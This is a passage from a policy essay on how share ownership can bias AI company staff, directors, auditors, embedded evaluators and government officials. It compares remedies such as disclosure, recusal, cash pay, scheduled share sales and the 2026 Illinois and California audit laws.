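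Cain and Banker (2020) are less hopeful about disclosure. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, they argue that it works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An AI evaluator is more likely to be biased without knowing it. If she discloses that she owns $2 million of shares, neither she nor her readers can tell whether to raise her risk estimate by 1% or by half. Moore, one of the coin-jar researchers, concludes in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that "we really ought to look more at eliminating" the conflicts.

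Disclosure is still worth having, mainly because it tells people when to get a second opinion. It costs the employee some privacy.

### Staying out of the decision

*Recusal* means staying out of a decision in which one has a conflict of interest. It can work even for people who think they are impartial, as long as a fixed rule determines who steps aside.

When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it allowed only a minority of directors to hold stakes and barred those who did from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. But someone has to decide which votes involve such a conflict. Ilya Sutskever had a very large stake and still voted to dismiss Sam Altman, a decision that greatly affected investors.

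Recusal is harder to use for staff. If everyone at Anthropic with shares stepped aside, there might be nobody left who understood the tests. A company could instead let shareholding staff run the tests and argue about the results, but require approval from at least one qualified person without shares. That keeps most of the expertise, though that person would still rely on evidence from colleagues who own shares.

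### Paying safety staff in cash

A company could pay its safety staff the same total in cash instead of shares, so a delay would no longer reduce their savings. No frontier company is known to do this for its safety staff as a group.

Recruits may think a cash offer is worse than shares with the same value on paper, because people who join an AI company usually expect it to grow. Suppose two researchers each get $300,000 on top of their salaries, one in cash and the other in shares. If the shares triple before the second researcher can sell them, she ends up with $900,000 and the first has $300,000, though the shares could also fall. Someone who could either do safety research or build products might choose products if only that job came with shares.

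Paying safety staff in cash while others receive shares would also leave the shares, and any influence that comes with them, to everyone else. Safety staff at Anthropic would have no shares to pledge to charity, so they would get no Class E votes and might lose their say in overruling the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They would have less money to give to AI safety groups. Colleagues who stood to lose money from a delay might also resent being asked for one by someone who didn't.

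Paying everyone in cash would avoid these problems, and might reduce the optimism that spreads among colleagues who all own shares. Young companies pay in shares largely because they can't afford to do this. Anthropic could probably afford it for new staff, but existing staff would keep their shares.

A cheaper option is to replace shares with cash only for the people who certify that a model is safe enough to release. Giving 30 people $1 million a year each in place of shares would cost $30 million a year, less than Anthropic spent on computing per day in early 2026. They would still depend on Anthropic for their salaries. Guaranteeing them two years' pay if the company dismissed them would reduce that dependence, but they could still be biased in favour of their employer and friends.

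### Giving shares away or selling them

An irrevocable gift of shares to a charity removes the donor's private interest in them, but she will still want their price to rise for the charity's sake until it sells them. A pledge does less, because she could change her mind. Gifts don't have to reduce the donor's influence. Dario Amodei, for example, kept his votes. But someone who gives away most of her savings may find it harder to resign, because she will depend more on her salary.

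Selling removes the interest completely, but choosing when to sell creates a new conflict. An employee who plans to sell in June has a reason to want bad news delayed until July. A trading plan that fixes the dates or prices in advance reduces this conflict. After adopting one, ordinary employees must wait at least 30 days before the first sale, and directors and senior officers at least 90.

The hypothetical engineer with 23,400 locked shares could adopt a plan to sell a quarter of them every three months from June 2027. She would finish in March 2028, but her last 10,000 options vest in November 2027, so the plan should cover those too. She could cancel the plan if the price was rising, unless she had promised her employer not to. Selling early can be expensive if the price then jumps, as Anthropic's did after its low in November.

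The effect also depends on what she buys with the money. Suppose she moves $2 million from Anthropic shares into a fund that tracks the American stock market, with 2% of the fund in Anthropic and 35% in AI-related companies overall.

- A delay at Anthropic cuts its share price by 10%. This would have cost her $200,000, but now costs her $4,000.
- A slowdown across the industry cuts all AI-related shares by 5%. This would have cost her $100,000, and now costs her $35,000.

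The fund almost eliminates her financial interest in her employer's success, but she keeps about a third of her interest in the industry's success. Participants in a 2024 online discussion suggested ways to reduce that remaining interest, such as funds that leave out technology companies or invest outside the United States. Those funds would probably do worse in an AI boom.

One participant asked whether worried people should go further and bet against AI companies. That would give them a financial reason to exaggerate the danger, and many listed companies forbid employees from betting against the company's shares.

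### Are directors without shares unbiased but powerless?

Anthropic's ban on financial interests covers its trustees but not its directors. Most large American companies pay directors partly in shares to make them care about the share price. A company that wanted directors to put safety first could pay them in cash and require them to sell any shares they already owned. This might put off some good candidates, but many directors of large companies are already rich.

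A director with no shares can still be biased. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, yet he led its rapid expansion. Adam D'Angelo, one of the independent directors who dismissed him, ran Quora, which sells access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. Another, Helen Toner, worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy had helped found. A rule against equity would not have removed these interests, though these examples don't show that the directors acted on them.

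The claim that such directors lack allies fits what happened at OpenAI, where the independent directors lost to staff and investors who owned shares. But Sutskever also lost, though he owned billions of dollars in shares and many researchers admired him. Owning shares would not have given Toner a better explanation for the dismissal or made the staff trust her.

The board may also have lost allies by avoiding conflicts of interest. Reid Hoffman, a well-connected investor, left it in March 2023 because his other AI investments could conflict with OpenAI's interests. Two more directors left that year for other reasons, and the board shrank from nine members to six. A larger board might not have dismissed Altman, or might have made his dismissal last. Directors without shares probably need their own lawyers and technical advisers, and regular contact with staff before a crisis begins.

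### What do the 2026 laws require of auditors?

Illinois passed the first state law requiring large AI developers to have a yearly independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California passed two laws in September, one on registering AI auditors and one on voluntary checks. The table compares them with the federal rules for accountants who audit listed companies.

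| Rule | Must the company hire a checker? | Financial ties | Moving between jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No waiting period, but the report must list conflicts |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors who check compliance with state law must register from 2029 | No interest likely to impair independence | No job talks during the audit, and a 12-month wait before auditing one's own former area |
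| California SB 813 | No | The state must consider how the organisation manages them | No specific rule |
| Accountants | Yes, every year | No direct investment by the firm, the audit team or their close family | Usually a one-year wait before taking a senior financial job at the client |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't define "financial interest". It clearly bars an audit firm that owns Anthropic shares from auditing Anthropic, but if one of the firm's employees owned 500 shares, it might only require the audit report to list that as a conflict. The law also bans payments that depend on the audit's results. It doesn't clearly cover grants from a developer's staff, because a grant gives neither side a claim on the other's profits.

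California's final wording is looser than some earlier drafts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed a 2025 version of AB 1405 that would have barred any auditor with a financial interest in the company. The final law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars only interests that "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence. It sets no figure, though an auditor with $50 of shares would probably pass and one with $500,000 would not. An earlier draft also stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. Now an auditor can start job talks as soon as the audit ends, and the new job may come with shares worth far more than her audit pay.

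SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is voluntary, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. It requires a state agency to write criteria for approving independent verification organisations. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may charge market rates but can't let their pay depend on the results, and must report changes in funding that affect their independence. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the court may consider an audit that followed these standards, which gives the developer some reason to pay for one.

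The rules for accountants are stricter about shares. A member of the audit team may not own even one share of the client, though she can hold a diversified fund that does. The lead partner must hand the client over after five years. Congress tightened the rules after the 2001 collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from consulting for it than from auditing it. Accounting firms can no longer provide certain services, such as bookkeeping, to the companies they audit, but those companies still pay them. AB 1405 lets licensed accountants follow their profession's code instead of the bill's independence test. In California, an accountant may therefore face a stricter ban on shares than an AI specialist doing the same work.

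Applying the accountants' rules to everyone would exclude some of the people who know most about testing AI. A researcher who left Anthropic with locked shares couldn't audit the company until she had sold them, probably no earlier than May 2027. Excluding her seems reasonable for an official audit, since others can do the work in the meantime, but it would be a greater loss for a specialised test that only a few dozen people can run.

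### May embedded evaluators own shares?

*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a company for months with much of the access its own staff have. In September 2026, Amodei promised to admit them, and Altman matched the promise. Later that month, six companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that these steps are voluntary and that no common rules protect evaluators from conflicts of interest.

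Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating". This wording doesn't cover shares in rivals, so an evaluator who owned shares in OpenAI could gain if her report delayed Anthropic's next model.

METR has six people at Anthropic, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove information only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the company has removed too much.

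Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough, regardless of who owns shares. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that accountants with such ties would have to step aside. That is true of very close relationships. In 2016 the accounting firm EY paid $9.3 million to settle charges that two of its partners had become too close to executives at companies they audited. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. But METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for money. It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

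AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluation organisations should have no other significant business with frontier AI companies. Anthropic uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, but the two also set up a joint business group in December 2025 to help companies use Claude. Accenture therefore probably fails this condition, even if none of its evaluators owns a share.

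OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It doesn't appear to have made a public promise like Anthropic's about evaluators' shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they give less access than Altman promised. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

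Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, shows why a ban on owning shares in the company under evaluation isn't enough. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so a rival may partly own one of OpenAI's evaluators. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned it down, but evaluators who hope that a company will buy their firm have a reason to please it. If Anthropic still owned part of Goodfire, the Illinois law would stop Anthropic from hiring the firm for its yearly audit, but would not stop OpenAI from doing so.

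Evaluators also depend on information from employees who own shares and can lose their jobs. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, staff with a lot of unvested shares may now say less to evaluators, even if the evaluators are independent.

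### What happens when AI researchers join the government?

Officials in the US executive branch face stricter rules than anyone at an AI company. Under a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, they may not take a substantial part in a government matter that they know will affect their own financial interests. The interests of a spouse, a minor child and any organisation they are negotiating with for a job also count. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five if the violation was wilful.

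The statute covers decisions about one company, such as a contract to test Claude, and rules aimed at a small industry, such as frontier AI development. It doesn't cover very broad policy, such as a general plan for economic growth.

Suppose a researcher leaves Anthropic for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and owns 20,000 shares. At $126 each they are worth $2.52 million, so she can't work on tests of Claude. She has three main options:

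- She can sell the shares. If the government certifies that she needs to sell, she can put off the capital gains tax by moving the money into government bonds or diversified funds.
- She can keep the shares and stay out of matters that affect Anthropic, which might rule out much of the job she was hired to do.
- She can ask for a waiver. The official who appointed her can grant one after deciding that her interest isn't large enough to be likely to affect her work.

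Small holdings in listed companies are exempt, up to $15,000 for a matter that involves specific companies. At $126 a share, that is 119 Anthropic shares. This exemption didn't apply before Anthropic was listed, so even one share could have been a problem. Diversified funds are exempt whatever their size, so a market index fund that holds Anthropic is allowed.

Waivers can greatly weaken the statute. The White House gave David Sacks waivers that let him advise on AI and cryptocurrency while he kept some of his technology investments. A waiver can be sensible when the interest is small compared with the adviser's wealth, but the person who grants it often wants to keep the adviser.

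Ian Hogarth had invested in Anthropic and written publicly about the dangers of advanced AI before he became the first chair of the British government's AI taskforce in 2023. The government said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building advanced AI models. His case suggests that a safety-minded investor will sometimes give up shares to take an influential public job.

An official who has sold their shares may still be loyal to former colleagues. A separate US rule normally keeps new officials out of matters involving a former employer for a year, though their agency can make an exception. If the employer gave them an unusual payment of more than $10,000 for joining the government, they must stay out for two years. This makes it harder for a company to reward someone for taking a post that oversees it.

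These rules make it more expensive to move into government. The hypothetical engineer would lose unvested options worth $800,000 at the offer price if she left Anthropic now, and take a large pay cut. If too few people accept those losses, the government will have independent officials who know less about frontier AI than the staff of the companies they are supposed to check.

### Which problems does each remedy leave?

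| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Outsiders' ignorance of the conflict | The conflict itself, and possibly more exaggeration |
| Recusal | Biased votes by people with shares | Their influence on colleagues and on the evidence |
| Cash pay for safety staff | Their financial interest in a fast release | Dependence on the employer, and everyone else's shares |
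| Irrevocable gifts | The donor's private interest | Her hopes for the charity until it sells, and its dependence on her |
| Scheduled sales | Financial interest over time, and the temptation to time a sale | Interest in shares not yet sold, and loyalty to the employer |
| Moving into broad funds | Most of the interest in one company | Some interest in the AI industry |
| Trustees and directors without shares | Their financial interest in growth | Other ties, and reliance on shareholding staff |
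| Independent auditors and embedded evaluators | Reliance on the company's own account | Friendships, hopes of future work, and the company's control of access |
| Government conflict rules | Officials' financial interests | Waivers, loyalty to former colleagues, and a shortage of experts |
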